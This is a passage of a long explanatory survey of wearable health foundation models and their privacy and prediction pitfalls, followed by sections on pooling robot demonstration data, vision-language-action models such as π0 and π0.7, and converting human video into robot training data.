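After this training, the model can turn a recording into an embedding, a short list of numbers that summarises it. *Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic Health Age Using Wearables and Blood Biomarkers* (2026) uses a later model of this kind to compress a day's 37,440 values into 384. Engineers can train a small model, called a probe, to make predictions from the embedding, which needs labelled data from far fewer people than training a model on the raw signals. They can also fine-tune the whole model, adjusting all its parameters for the new task.

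LSM was trained on data from 165,090 people. After fine-tuning, it distinguished eight activities with 68.5% accuracy, compared with 53.2% for a network of the same design trained from scratch. With only a probe, its accuracy was 49.4%, so pretraining helped on this task only when the team then fine-tuned the whole model.

### Coping with missing data

People take watches off to shower and charge them, and watches switch sensors off to save power. LSM's developers dealt with the resulting gaps by drawing straight lines between the readings on either side, which put invented readings into the model along with real ones. Its successor, LSM-2, marks gaps instead. *LSM-2* reports that none of its 1.6 million day-long records was complete and that 49% of the average record was missing. The model ignores every value covered by the mask

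$$M = M^{\text{inherited}} \lor M^{\text{artificial}}$$

which combines the real gaps with those that the computer adds for practice. Training scores the model only on the artificial gaps, because nobody knows what belongs in the real ones. The practice gaps also resemble real failures. Some remove every signal for a stretch of time, as if the watch were on a charger, and others remove one signal for the whole day.

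This made the model less sensitive to missing data. The researchers measured activity recognition with the F1 score, which is high only when a model finds most of the true cases and most of its positive answers are right. When they removed all accelerometer data, LSM-2's score fell from 0.47 to 0.20, while LSM's fell from 0.47 to 0.14.

However, general training seems to help mainly when labels are scarce. An ordinary network trained only to recognise the 20 activities scored 0.73, far above LSM-2's 0.47. The activity data included about 5,000 labelled examples of each activity. LSM-2 did better on hypertension, where the labels came from just 1,250 people, scoring 0.65 against 0.52.

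Some gaps in wearable data are hard to find. Apple's HealthKit, the software that stores health data on iPhones, does not record whether a device was being worn, so an hour without steps could mean that someone was reading or that their phone was on a desk.

### Adding words and weeks

SensorLM, which Google researchers presented in 2025, links watch data to language. People rarely describe their watch data in writing, so the researchers used templates to generate captions for data from 103,643 people. Some captions give averages, some describe trends, and some name activities, sleep periods or moods that users had logged. One caption notes that a person logged feeling frustrated at minute 1,110 of the day (6:30 p.m.). The model learns to match recordings with their captions and to write captions itself.

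*SensorLM* reports that its model could sort recordings into 20 activities without further training, with an AUROC of 0.84. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Google's general chatbot model Gemini 2.0, given the same data as a table, scored 0.51. But SensorLM's training captions had already named activities, and a version trained on captions that described only trends scored 0.50. The full model's ability therefore came largely from the activity names in its captions, although it also recognised some activities that the captions had left out, such as snowboarding, which resembles skiing.

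Apple's researchers used longer periods and coarser data. Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sensor Data*, trained a model called WBM on 27 quantities that Apple devices already calculate, including steps, walking speed and resting heart rate. The data covered 15 million weeks from 161,855 people, and each example was one week, hour by hour. They dropped parts of each week and trained the model to give two weeks from the same person similar embeddings that differed from other people's. They also tried training it to fill in hidden data, but this worked poorly, possibly because hourly behaviour is noisy.

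Erturk and colleagues tested WBM on 57 predictions, 47 of which concerned past diagnoses and medicines. On 39 of those 47, WBM beat a simple method that used weekly averages, age, sex and body mass index, but the typical gain was only 0.017 in AUROC. The gains were larger for conditions that come and go. AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.75 for respiratory infection and from 0.80 to 0.86 for pregnancy. Adding an earlier Apple model of the raw pulse signal raised the AUROC for pregnancy to 0.92. For diabetes, the pulse model alone did better than WBM.

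### The models of 2026

Google researchers presented SensorFM, the five-million-person model, in May 2026. Like LSM-2, it learns by filling in gaps in its data, which consist of 34 signals recorded every minute. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* claims more than one trillion minutes of data, but also gives the total as about 2 billion hours, which is 120 billion minutes.

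| Model | People | Hours of data | Signals | Length of one example | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSM (2024) | 165,090 | Up to 40 million | 26 per minute | 5 hours | Filling in hidden signal |
| LSM-2 (2025) | 60,440 | 40 million | 26 per minute | 1 day | Filling in hidden signal, with real gaps marked |
| SensorLM (2025) | 103,643 | 59.7 million | 26 per minute | 1 day | Matching and writing captions |
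| WBM (2025) | 161,855 | 2.5 billion | 27 per hour | 1 week | Matching weeks from the same person |
| SensorFM (2026) | 5 million | 2 billion | 34 per minute | 1 day | Filling in hidden signal, with real gaps marked |

The Google team trained SensorFM in four sizes. With data from all five million people, average AUROC on yes-or-no predictions rose from 0.66 for the smallest version to 0.75 for the largest. The largest version scored only 0.63 when trained on data from 5,000 people. Increasing the number of people from 500,000 to five million improved its score by less than 0.01.

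SensorFM beat a model that used hand-designed features on 34 of 35 predictions. Its results were more mixed against a model that used no watch data, only facts such as a person's age and sex. SensorFM scored 0.79 for hypertension, against 0.76 for that model, but scored lower for pre-diabetes, 0.70 against 0.73. Its lead was much larger for smoking (0.87 against 0.63) and for taking medication for depression or anxiety (0.82 against 0.59).

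Outsiders cannot easily check these results because Google's and Apple's datasets are private. Erturk and colleagues could not release even their trained model because of the terms on which people had given their data. In *OpenMHC*, Schuetz, Bai and colleagues (2026) released data from 11,894 people who had agreed to share it with qualified researchers worldwide, and rebuilt LSM-2 and WBM to train on it. Other researchers can therefore test the methods, though not the original models.

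The rebuilt LSM-2 did best overall, with errors 16.5% lower than those of a simple linear model. XGBoost, a standard method given 495 hand-designed features, came close at 12.3%. In predicting medical conditions, no method beat the linear model, the only one given age, sex and BMI. Together with the SensorFM comparison, this suggests that much of the success in predicting disease comes from estimating the wearer's age and weight.

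Schuetz and colleagues' study also has weaknesses. Its participants were 77% men, and half of them contributed about a week of data or less. The rebuilt WBM was at a disadvantage because it had to fall back on the linear model for the 63% of test cases that had no week with enough wear. Using hourly data may also have hurt its results. When the team gave LSM-2 hourly data and the same training group as WBM, LSM-2's advantage over the linear model shrank from 16.6% to 4.5%.

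### Where the labels come from

A watch measures acceleration, light reflected from the skin, temperature and the skin's electrical conductance. Software calculates steps and heart rate from these signals by fairly direct rules, which engineers can check by counting steps or recording the heart's electrical activity. Stress, mood and illness have to be inferred, and a model can learn to infer them only from labels that someone has assigned.

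Most of those labels come from asking people. Of SensorFM's 35 predictions, 21 have labels from what people reported about themselves, eight from standard questionnaires, and six from laboratory tests. The heart disease label means that a person reported being diagnosed with it, so anyone with undiagnosed disease counts as healthy. In Schuetz and colleagues' data, the labels also lack dates of diagnosis, so a model that detects diabetes may have detected its treatment or changes that people made after their diagnosis.

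The word "stress" can also mislead. SensorFM's label for persistent stress is based on a score of at least 14 on a questionnaire about how a person has felt over the past month, so it cannot show whether they are stressed at a given moment. About 65% of participants met the threshold, so a program that labeled everyone as stressed would be right about 65% of the time.

A model may predict anxiety well by relying on something other than the wearer's feelings. When the LSM-2 researchers removed the accelerometer data, the model's F1 score for anxiety fell by 11%. Removing any other sensor lowered it by an average of 0.5%. The researchers suggest that movement data help to separate mental stress from the effects of exercise. The model may also be recognising a daily routine common among people with anxiety, in which case it could wrongly predict anxiety in someone whose routine has changed because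 of a new baby or a broken ankle.

Similar caution applies when a model fills gaps in its data. SensorFM could fill in a missing hour of data and recover the day's total deep sleep with 99.9% accuracy. That figure measures agreement with what the watch would have recorded, not with a sleep laboratory's measurements. The missing hour is also only about 4% of a day, so even a crude guess would usually come close to the watch's total.

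### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose a watch detects an illness with 90% sensitivity, so it flags 90 of every 100 people who have the illness. Its specificity is 95%, so it correctly stays silent for 95 of every 100 who do not. If 1% of wearers are ill, then among 10,000 wearers there are 100 ill people, of whom 90 get an alarm. But 5% of the 9,900 healthy wearers get one too, which is 495 people. The share of alarms that are right is

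$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.01}{0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} = \frac{90}{585} \approx 15\%$$

Specificity would have to rise from 95% to about 99.1% for half the alarms to be right. Raising sensitivity would hardly help, because even with perfect sensitivity only about 17% of alarms would be right.

Watches also test people repeatedly. If this one ran its test weekly and each error were independent, about 93% of healthy wearers would get at least one false alarm within a year. In practice, errors tend to recur in the same people, perhaps because of an unusual heart rhythm, so fewer wearers would get a false alarm, but some of them would get many.

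SensorFM's results for heart disease show the effect in real data. Only about 35 of the 1,524 people (2.3%) had reported a diagnosis. The model's AUROC was 0.71, but its F1 score was only 0.11. With that F1 score, if the model found half the true cases, only about 6% of its positive predictions would be right. It could still be worthwhile if the next step were a cheap and harmless test. The Google team says the model's predictions are for screening and tracking and do not replace a diagnosis.

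### When advice changes the data

Predictions from watches increasingly reach people as advice. The SensorFM team had Gemini 3 Flash write health summaries for 31 people, with and without SensorFM's predictions, and four doctors rated them. The doctors preferred the summaries that used predictions, and rated them about as highly as summaries that used people's actual results. This is weak evidence that the predictions were accurate, because the actual results covered only metabolic health, while the predictions also covered sleep and mental health. The doctors also showed no agreement on which summaries had justified their claims.

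Once people act on advice, the watch records the changed behaviour, and the next model trains on it. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this problem performative prediction. Ordinary training assumes that the data stay the same whatever the model predicts. Perdomo and colleagues let the data $D(\theta)$ depend on the model $\theta$, and asked when repeated retraining settles on a model that is the best fit to the data it causes:

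$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta^*)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction about a recording $z$. They proved that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model.

A hypothetical app forecasts how many steps someone will walk each day and shows them the number. Without the app they walk 4,000 steps, but each step in the forecast adds half a step to their daily total. A forecast of 4,000 therefore leads them to walk 6,000. The app retrains and forecasts 6,000, so they walk 7,000. After the next retraining they walk 7,500, and with further rounds both the forecast and the steps approach 8,000. A forecast of 8,000 would be exactly right, but it is twice what they would have walked without the app. If each forecast step added more than one real step, the numbers would keep growing until the person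 could walk no further.

Conversely, useful warnings can look less accurate than they are because people act on them. Suppose a watch warns 100 people, 60 of whom would have fallen ill, and resting prevents half of those illnesses. The records now show 30 illnesses after 100 warnings, so the warnings look half as accurate as they were. A model retrained on these records may learn that the warning signs are fairly harmless and stop giving the warning. Developers can avoid this by recording who saw which advice and withholding some of it at random. Withholding advice is easy to defend for step targets but much harder to defend for signs of a dangerous infection.

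*Wearable Foundation Models Should Go Beyond Static Encoders* (2026) argues that the next models should follow people over long periods and anticipate changes in their health. Such models would then have to separate changes that would have happened anyway from those caused by the models' own earlier advice.

### Finding a person in nameless data

Removing names does not make body data anonymous. In an early example, the exercise app Strava published a world map in November 2017 that combined its users' recorded routes without naming them. In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, pointed out that the map revealed military bases and the routes that soldiers ran around them. The routes stood out in deserts because almost nobody except foreign soldiers used the app there.

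Strava's map exposed groups and places, but movement can also reveal individuals. In 2023 Vivek Nair and colleagues studied 55,541 players of a virtual-reality game that involves slicing blocks in time to music. Their program identified the right player 94% of the time from 100 seconds of head and hand movement, and 73% of the time from 10 seconds. Linking data stripped of names back to the person it came from is called re-identification.

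These rates do not apply directly to watches. A headset and two hand controllers record detailed movement many times a second, and everyone in the study was playing the same game. A consumer watch usually keeps one summary a minute, and its wearers are doing different things. But watches record for months, and people's routines differ a great deal.

WBM is trained to give two weeks of one person's data similar embeddings and other people's weeks different ones, which is close to a re-identification task. Someone with a week of a colleague's data could try to match it to a nameless record by comparing embeddings. Combined with Apple's pulse model, WBM also estimated age to within about 2.5 years on average and identified sex almost perfectly, so deleting age and sex from a record would offer little protection. Narayanswamy and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully anonymise some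 of the data behind LSM.

### What privacy methods can protect

The simplest protection is to make predictions on the watch or phone, so that a person's recordings never reach a company's server. This uses battery power and favours small models. SensorFM's smallest version has 100,000 adjustable numbers, which take up about 0.2 megabytes at two bytes each. Its largest has 100 million, which take up about 200 megabytes. A recent phone can hold the largest version, but a watch could need a smaller, less accurate one. On-device prediction also doesn't protect the people whose recordings were used to train the model.

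In federated learning, which Google researchers introduced in 2016, each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model's numbers, which a server averages. These updates can be much bigger than the data a device trains on. Ten weeks of SensorFM's signals for one person come to about 14 megabytes at four bytes per value, while one uncompressed update to the largest model would be 400 megabytes. Compression and smaller models shrink the updates, but training takes many rounds. The updates can also reveal training data. In 2019 Ligeng Zhu and colleagues reconstructed training images from a model's updates. Cryptography can hide each person's update from the server, but it requires more computing and makes faulty or malicious updates harder to spot.

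Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from the finished model. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined it in 2006. A training method $A$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's data and any set of outcomes $S$,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S]$$

Including your data can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely when $\varepsilon = 1$. The limit rises to nearly 3,000 times when $\varepsilon = 8$, which gives very little protection. To meet the condition, engineers cap how much each person's data can affect the model and add random noise.

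That noise distorts results more when they are based on fewer people. Suppose Google published only the number of people in its test data who had reported heart disease, which was about 35. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the standard noise would typically shift the count by one or two. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it would shift it by about 14, or 40% of the total. Training a model uses the data thousands of times, and each use adds to the privacy loss. With data from five million people, general training would probably still work despite the noise. The damage would be worse when engineers adapt the model to a rare disease using a few dozen patients, who may have the most to lose from exposure.

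Even combined, these methods do not restrict what the finished model predicts or who receives its predictions. A company could train a pregnancy detector with strong privacy protections for the volunteers, run it entirely on employees' watches, and send only the result to their manager. Preventing that requires rules about how models are used, such as the European Union's ban on most emotion recognition at work.

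## How robot data was pooled to train general policies, 2016 to 2026

Google's largest wearable model could use data from five million people who already wore watches. No comparable population of robots existed, so for years most laboratories trained their own robot on their own recordings, usually for a single task. From 2016, developers began to combine recordings from many robots and train one policy on all of them.

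### Robots that practised by themselves

The first large collections came from robots working without demonstrators. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016), between 6 and 14 robot arms at Google made more than 800,000 attempts over two months to pick household and office objects out of bins. People only changed the objects and switched the machines on. At first the arms moved at random and succeeded in 10% to 30% of attempts. Each robot scored its own attempts, counting a grasp as successful if its fingers stopped more than a centimetre apart. To detect thin objects, it also compared photographs of the bin taken before and after it opened its gripper.

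The team trained a network to estimate the chance that a given movement would end in a successful grasp. To choose a movement, the software scored 64 candidates, kept the best six, drew 64 more that resembled them, and went through this cycle three times. It chose again two to five times a second, so the arm could correct a bad approach. In its first 30 grasp attempts while emptying a bin of unfamiliar objects, this system failed 17.5% of the time, compared with 50.8% for a hand-designed system and 33.7% for a version that planned from one picture and then moved without new images. When trained on only about the first eighth of the training attempts, the system failed 47.5% of the time.

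Levine and colleagues did not expect the policy to work on a very different robot. They also did not expect it to work on shelves, because every attempt had been over a flat surface. The method also needs a task that a robot can score by itself. No simple measurement shows whether a cup is clean or a shirt is well folded, so developers relied on human demonstrations for tasks like these.

### From one kitchen to 34 laboratories

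Google later spent 17 months gathering about 130,000 human demonstrations for *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022). It used 13 wheeled robots, mostly in a mock-up of an office kitchen, and averaged about 250 demonstrations a day across the fleet. The demonstrations covered more than 700 instructions, such as picking up a can or opening a drawer, and a single policy carried out those instructions with 97% success. The policy divided the range of each quantity it controlled, such as the gripper's height, into 256 steps and chose one step for each, three times a second.

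A year later, in *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) combined 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories into one with more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. These robots had different joints, cameras and control software, so the researchers reduced every action to seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it was open. Some datasets recorded positions and others speeds, so the same seven numbers could produce quite different movements on two robots.

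Pooling still helped laboratories that had little data. The team retrained the RT-1 design on recordings from nine kinds of robot, and on five small datasets its average success rate was 50% higher than that of the laboratories' own methods. But on Google's own tasks, where data was plentiful, the pooled version succeeded in 73% of attempts, compared with 92% for the original, because the network was too small to learn from such varied data. RT-2-X, a much larger network with 55 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), reached 91%.

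RT-2-X also learned skills from other robots' data. The researchers asked a Google robot to perform tasks that appeared only in Bridge, a dataset recorded on a different robot. RT-2-X succeeded 75.8% of the time, compared with 27.3% for a model trained only on the Google robot's data.

### Cheaper ways to demonstrate

Other researchers were making demonstrations cheaper to record. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes ALOHA, a two-armed teleoperation system built for less than $20,000 from off-the-shelf arms, webcams and 3D-printed parts. The software records the position of the operator's two leader arms as the action, because the gap between them and the robot's arms determines how hard the robot pushes. A policy trained on 50 demonstrations of a task, or about 10 minutes of recording, learned to do things like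 slotting in a battery with 80% to 90% success.

ALOHA's policy also popularised predicting several actions at once, in a chunk, to limit the growth of small errors. A task of 100 steps in chunks of 10 has only 10 decision points. If the policy errs on 1% of decisions in both cases, chunking cuts the worst-case bound from Ross and Bagnell's proof from 100 lost steps to 10, or one chunk. In practice the error rate per chunk will probably be higher, because predicting ten movements is harder than predicting one. A robot that finishes each chunk before looking again also reacts late, so Zhao and colleagues had the policy predict a new chunk at every step and averaged the overlapping predictions.

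Google DeepMind and its partners built an improved version of ALOHA that made collection faster. *ALOHA 2* (2024) describes a fleet that can record thousands of demonstrations a day, many times RT-1's rate, though the tasks differ.

People can also demonstrate tasks without a robot. In *Universal Manipulation Interface*, the source of the plate-washing robot, they do the task with a handheld gripper that has a GoPro camera on it. The gripper costs $73 in parts and the camera kit $298. Engineers mount the same fingers and camera on the robot, so its images look almost the same as those recorded in the demonstrations. Software calculates the gripper's path from the video and the camera's motion sensors, with an average position error of 6 millimetres.

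Demonstrating how to place a cup on a saucer with a handheld gripper was more than three times as fast as teleoperating a robot with a SpaceMouse (a knob on a desktop base), though only about half as fast as using bare hands. Three people collected 1,400 demonstrations in 30 places in 12 person-hours. The resulting policy succeeded in 43 of 60 attempts at two places that were not in its training data, a café table and a fountain. A policy trained only on recordings from one laboratory failed all 20 attempts and did not move towards the cup. Variety of places therefore seems to matter a great deal, and a person can carry a gripper into a café far more easily than a pair of robot arms.

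### Inside a vision-language-action model

RT-2-X is a VLA that outputs robot actions as strings of numbers, as if they were words. Many later VLAs generate movement differently. One example is π0, which Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) developed at the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence and described in *π0*. This policy often hit people in Zhou and colleagues' simulated tests.

To choose each movement, π0 takes in two or three camera images, an instruction and the robot's joint angles. An encoder turns each image into tokens, lists of numbers in the same format the model uses for words, and a simpler calculation does the same for the joint angles. The tokens enter a network of 3 billion parameters already trained on web data to relate words to pictures, so it can connect "cup" with the part of the image that shows one. A second network of 300 million parameters, the action expert,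 uses the first network's internal numbers to produce a chunk of 50 actions, which covers one second of movement on a robot that takes 50 commands a second.

The action expert produces exact values instead of choosing from 256 steps. It does this by flow matching, a technique that image and video generators also use, which starts with random numbers and moves them gradually towards a plausible action. During training, the computer takes a demonstrated chunk $A$, draws random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mixes the two:

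$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon$$

At $\tau = 0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $\tau = 1$ it is the demonstrated action. The network $v_\theta$ receives the mixture along with the observation $o$ (the images, instruction and joint angles), and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the action by minimising

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o) - (A - \epsilon) \big\|^2$$

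Black and colleagues print the target as $\epsilon - A$, but their procedure for generating actions requires the sign shown here. That procedure starts from noise and takes ten steps:

$$A^{\tau+0.1} = A^{\tau} + 0.1\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o)$$

Suppose the right command for one joint is 0.8 and the random start is −1.2. If the network correctly predicts a direction of 2.0, each of ten steps adds 0.2, and the command ends at 0.8.

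The random start helps when people do the same task in different ways. If half the demonstrators reached round the left of a bottle and half round the right, a network trained to give one best guess would tend to average the two paths and run into the bottle. With flow matching, some random starts lead to the left path and others to the right.

The team trained π0 on the Open X-Embodiment collection and about 10,000 hours of its own demonstrations, which covered 68 tasks on seven robot configurations. It then fine-tuned the model on smaller sets of high-quality demonstrations for difficult jobs such as folding laundry. Black and colleagues argue that a policy needs both kinds of data. High-quality demonstrations, like Pomerleau's driving data, contain too few mistakes to teach a policy how to recover from them. Lower-quality data includes recoveries, but a policy trained on it alone is slow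 and unreliable.

### What the newest models can do in unfamiliar homes

In April 2025 Physical Intelligence presented π0.5, a model that could clean up kitchens and bedrooms not in its training data, though the company called it "far from perfect". Physical Intelligence released π0.7 a year later and began offering its latest models to outside developers in October 2026.

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it, giving it sequences of three to six instructions for jobs such as tidying up and cleaning spills. It followed far more of the instructions than π0.5 did. Across the team's experiments, success rates were often above 90% for tasks in the training data, but between 60% and 80% for new tasks or for familiar tasks on a new robot.

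The model nevertheless showed some impressive new skills. It folded shirts on a pair of heavy industrial arms, although all its laundry data came from smaller robots. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten human operators who averaged 375 hours of teleoperation experience and had also never folded shirts on those arms. For longer jobs such as loading an air fryer, a person first had to talk the robot through each step. The team then trained a second policy on those spoken steps, and it could guide the robot without the person.

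π0.7 also copes better with a weakness from earlier experiments, in which policies recognised a scene and ignored the instruction. In its training data, robots clearing a table put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. Asked to do the reverse, π0.7 did much better than the company's earlier models.

Part of the improvement comes from labelling the training data. The recordings include failures and clumsy attempts, and each is labelled with its speed, its quality on a scale of 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot works, its prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. In a laundry-folding test, the model trained with labels kept improving as lower-quality recordings were added, while the one trained without labels could get worse.

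Ai and colleagues compare π0.7 with the company's earlier models and with human operators, but not with rival models such as Nvidia's GR00T or Xiaomi's, so these results do not show which developer leads.

### Predicting the scene as well as the action

A VLA goes from the present scene to a chunk of actions $A$. A world-action model, or WAM, also predicts how the scene will change. If $o'$ stands for the future images, a VLA learns the probabilities $p(A \mid o)$ and a WAM learns $p(o', A \mid o)$. One network can predict both together, or the prediction can proceed in two stages:

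$$p(o', A \mid o) = p(o' \mid o)\; p(A \mid o, o')$$

In a kitchen, the first stage might predict an image of the cup under the tap, and the second would find the movement that gets it there. Only the second stage needs recorded actions, so ordinary video can train the first, which is a large advantage when robot data is scarce. Research on world-action models (WAMs) is active, and *Rethinking Representations for World-Action Modeling* (2026) cites recent examples such as GigaWorld-Policy and AHA-WAM.

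π0.7 is a VLA that borrows this idea. A separate image generator can draw what the cameras should show a few seconds later, and it draws a new picture every four seconds or whenever the next step changes. Ai and colleagues found that the policy trained much faster with such pictures, because it only had to work out the movement between two images. The pictures also improved shirt folding on the unfamiliar arms. They were critical when the team asked the robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge, since the training data only showed the opposite.

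Predicting images takes extra computing, and a wrong image can send the robot towards the wrong result. A supervisor can check the images before the robot moves, but as with written reasoning, the check is only useful if the robot's actions follow the prediction.

### What an hour of robot data costs

Pooling made existing recordings more useful, but collecting each new hour of data still requires a robot, an operator and repairs. ALOHA's four arms account for about $17,800 of its budget. Because operators tire, Zhao and colleagues added rubber bands that carry part of the leader arms' weight, which made sessions of more than 30 minutes possible. At Google, the grippers wore down unevenly over months of grasping.

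As a rough estimate, a $20,000 system costs $10 per recorded hour if it lasts for 2,000 hours of recording. If the operator earns $10 an hour and spends half the time resetting the scene, wages add $20, for a total of $30 per recorded hour. At that rate, the 10,000 hours behind π0 would cost $300,000, which a startup can afford, and Goldberg's target of 100,000 years would cost about $26 billion. The lifetime and wage are assumptions, and the estimate leaves out repairs, rent and engineers. Humanoids and industrial arms also cost more than ALOHA's arms.

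A team could buy more than 50 hand-held grippers with cameras for the price of one ALOHA system. This difference explains much of the interest in recording people directly, whether with such devices or with plain video of their hands.

Open collections spread the cost of robot data across many users. BitRobot's *HIW500* (2026), made with the robot manufacturer Unitree and the AI platform Hugging Face, contains more than 500 hours of recordings of a teleoperated humanoid doing chores in real homes in Southeast Asia, such as sweeping floors and restocking fridges. Operators controlled the whole body of a Unitree G1, and the recordings include stereo images from its head and wrists and the positions of 29 joints. The collection has more than 148,000 labels for individual steps, or about one every 12 seconds. It is a twentieth the size of π0's private dataset, but its recordings vary in layout,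 lighting and clutter, a variety that RT-1's mock-up kitchen lacked.

### Tracing a behaviour to its source

Pooling also makes it harder to find out where a behaviour came from. If a robot running π0.7 puts a cup away dirty, the cause might be the developer's own demonstrations, another laboratory's dataset, video of people, or the web data behind its image-and-text model. It might also be an earlier robot policy, because π0.7's training data included recordings of robots controlled by its predecessors. A flaw in a shared dataset can affect several developers' models. Bridge, for example, was used to train both RT-2-X and π0.

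Developers can struggle to say which tasks a model has been trained on. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their data contains so many scenes and behaviours that they cannot definitively separate "seen" tasks from "unseen" ones. *Physical Intelligence Trained Its Robot on 2 Air Fryer Episodes*, on the website Live in the Future, reports that the robot data contained two recordings with an air fryer. In one, a robot pushed the appliance closed, and in the other, a robot put a plastic bottle inside. Neither involved cooking, so a search for recordings labelled "cooking" would have missed them, but both could have helped π0.7 when it later loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer.

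The most direct test of what data contributes is to remove some of it and train again. When O'Neill and colleagues left out Bridge, RT-2-X's success at the borrowed skills fell from 75.8% to 42.8%. That is good evidence that Bridge supplied much of the ability, though the score stayed above the original 27.3%, so other datasets probably contributed. Ai and colleagues removed the fifth of their robot data with the most varied tasks, and performance on new tasks fell much further than when they removed a random fifth. But each test requires training a large model again, so testing all 60 datasets in the Open X-Embodiment collection would take 60 training runs, and testing each recording would take more than a million.

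Data attribution tries to estimate the answer without retraining. *TUCO* (2026), which selects simulated demonstrations for training real robots, sets out a standard tool called the influence function. It estimates how a result $f$ would change if one training example $z$ counted slightly more:

$$\Psi(z) = -\nabla f^{\mathsf T}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z)$$

Here $\nabla \ell(z)$ describes how the error on that example changes with the model's parameters, and $\nabla f$ describes how the result changes with them. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the total training error curves, which determines how far the parameters would shift.

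Suppose a policy learns only the angle at which to tilt a cup, by minimising half the squared error. Four demonstrators tilt it by 10 degrees and a fifth by 30, so the policy learns the average, 14. With $f$ as the learned angle, $H$ is 1 and the fifth demonstration's influence is 30 − 14 = 16. Deleting that demonstration removes one-fifth of the total weight, so the estimate predicts a drop of 16 ÷ 5 = 3.2 degrees, to 10.8. Retraining gives 10. The estimate correctly identifies the demonstration responsible but understates its effect, because the formula is accurate only for very small changes in a demonstration's weight, and deletion is a large one.

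For π0's 3.3 billion parameters, $H$ would have about $10^{19}$ entries, so researchers need approximations. *CUPID* (2025) compresses the calculation for each example to 4,000 numbers. It also uses only one trained copy of the policy to save computation, although averaging over several would probably be more accurate.

Researchers also have to choose the right result to trace. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a policy's error on recorded actions does not always reflect how well it performs when it acts. The CUPID method therefore estimates how much each demonstration affected the robot's performance in actual attempts, by combining that demonstration's influence on the individual actions. For the dirty cup, this could identify demonstrations that made the failure more likely, which a person could then watch.

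Most of this work is meant to improve the choice of training data, not to explain accidents. *DataMIL* (2025) selects data for robots that learn by imitation, and *ATHENA* (2026) extends influence functions to policies that learn many tasks. A method can be accurate enough on average to filter out harmful demonstrations and still identify the wrong one as the cause of a particular accident. To confirm a suspected cause, an investigator would want to retrain the policy without it, which is the expensive step these methods are meant to avoid.

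An easier check is to record each demonstration's source in the training data. Allshire and colleagues gave every operator a code, and changing the code changed how their policy folded shirts. This let them show that the policy had learned one operator's careless habits. The check works only for sources that someone labelled before training.

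## Video of people becomes robot training data, 2025 to 2026

A video of someone washing a cup contains no motor commands, so a robot cannot copy it as it would a teleoperated demonstration. Developers therefore estimate the person's hand movements from the images and convert them into robot actions. In February 2026 Nvidia researchers did this with 20,854 hours of egocentric video, about twice the amount of robot data used to train π0. By August the company Dyna Robotics had trained a model on more than a million hours.

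### From images to actions

*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia's method. The software first has to work out how the camera moved, because it sits on the wearer's head. If the wearer leans 10 centimetres to the right while moving a cup 30 centimetres to the right, the hand moves only 20 centimetres relative to the camera. SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping) tracks fixed details of the room, such as the corner of a worktop, and calculates the camera's path from them.

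Another program estimates the position and orientation of 21 points on each hand, measured from the camera. One of these points is the wrist, and its pose in the room is

$$W_t = T_t\,H_t$$

where $T_t$ is the camera's position and orientation at time $t$ and $H_t$ is the wrist's position and orientation as seen from the camera. In the example, this adds the 10-centimetre lean to the 20-centimetre shift and recovers the true 30. The software then expresses the movement relative to where the wrist started:

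$$\Delta W_t = W_0^{-1}\,W_t$$

The result amounts to an instruction to move a given distance in a given direction and turn by a given angle. A robot can follow it from wherever its own wrist is, so where the person stood no longer matters.

Matching the fingers takes more work. The robot hand in Nvidia's main experiments has 22 joints, and for every image a program searches for the 22 angles that best reproduce the person's hand pose without bending a joint past its limit. Each search starts from the angles found for the previous image, and a filter smooths the sequence of angles to reduce trembling.

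Many robots have only a two-pronged gripper. For these, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, measure the distance between the tips of the thumb and index finger and convert it to a number between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). If 2 centimetres counts as closed and 10 as open, a gap of 6 centimetres becomes 0.5. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found it hard to judge from video how open a hand is while it holds something, so they left grip out of the human data. Their policy learned when to open and close its gripper from robot data alone.

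These estimates are often wrong, and teams discard a lot of footage. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo et al., 2026) started with about 18,000 hours of video and kept about 1,850. Datasets also use different conventions for details such as which way a wrist's axes point. When *Open-HumanWAM* converted four datasets to one convention before training, success in its hardest simulated test rose from 18.0% to 26.4%, with the same videos.

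### How Nvidia trained its policy

Zheng and colleagues trained a VLA in three stages, starting with the 20,854 hours of video. The video covers 9,869 scenes, with more footage from shops than from homes. It includes the 829 hours of *EgoDex*, recorded with a headset that tracks hands more precisely than software can from ordinary video. The model learned to predict the wearer's next hand movements from an image and an instruction. Because a person has no robot joint readings, the model received a placeholder instead.

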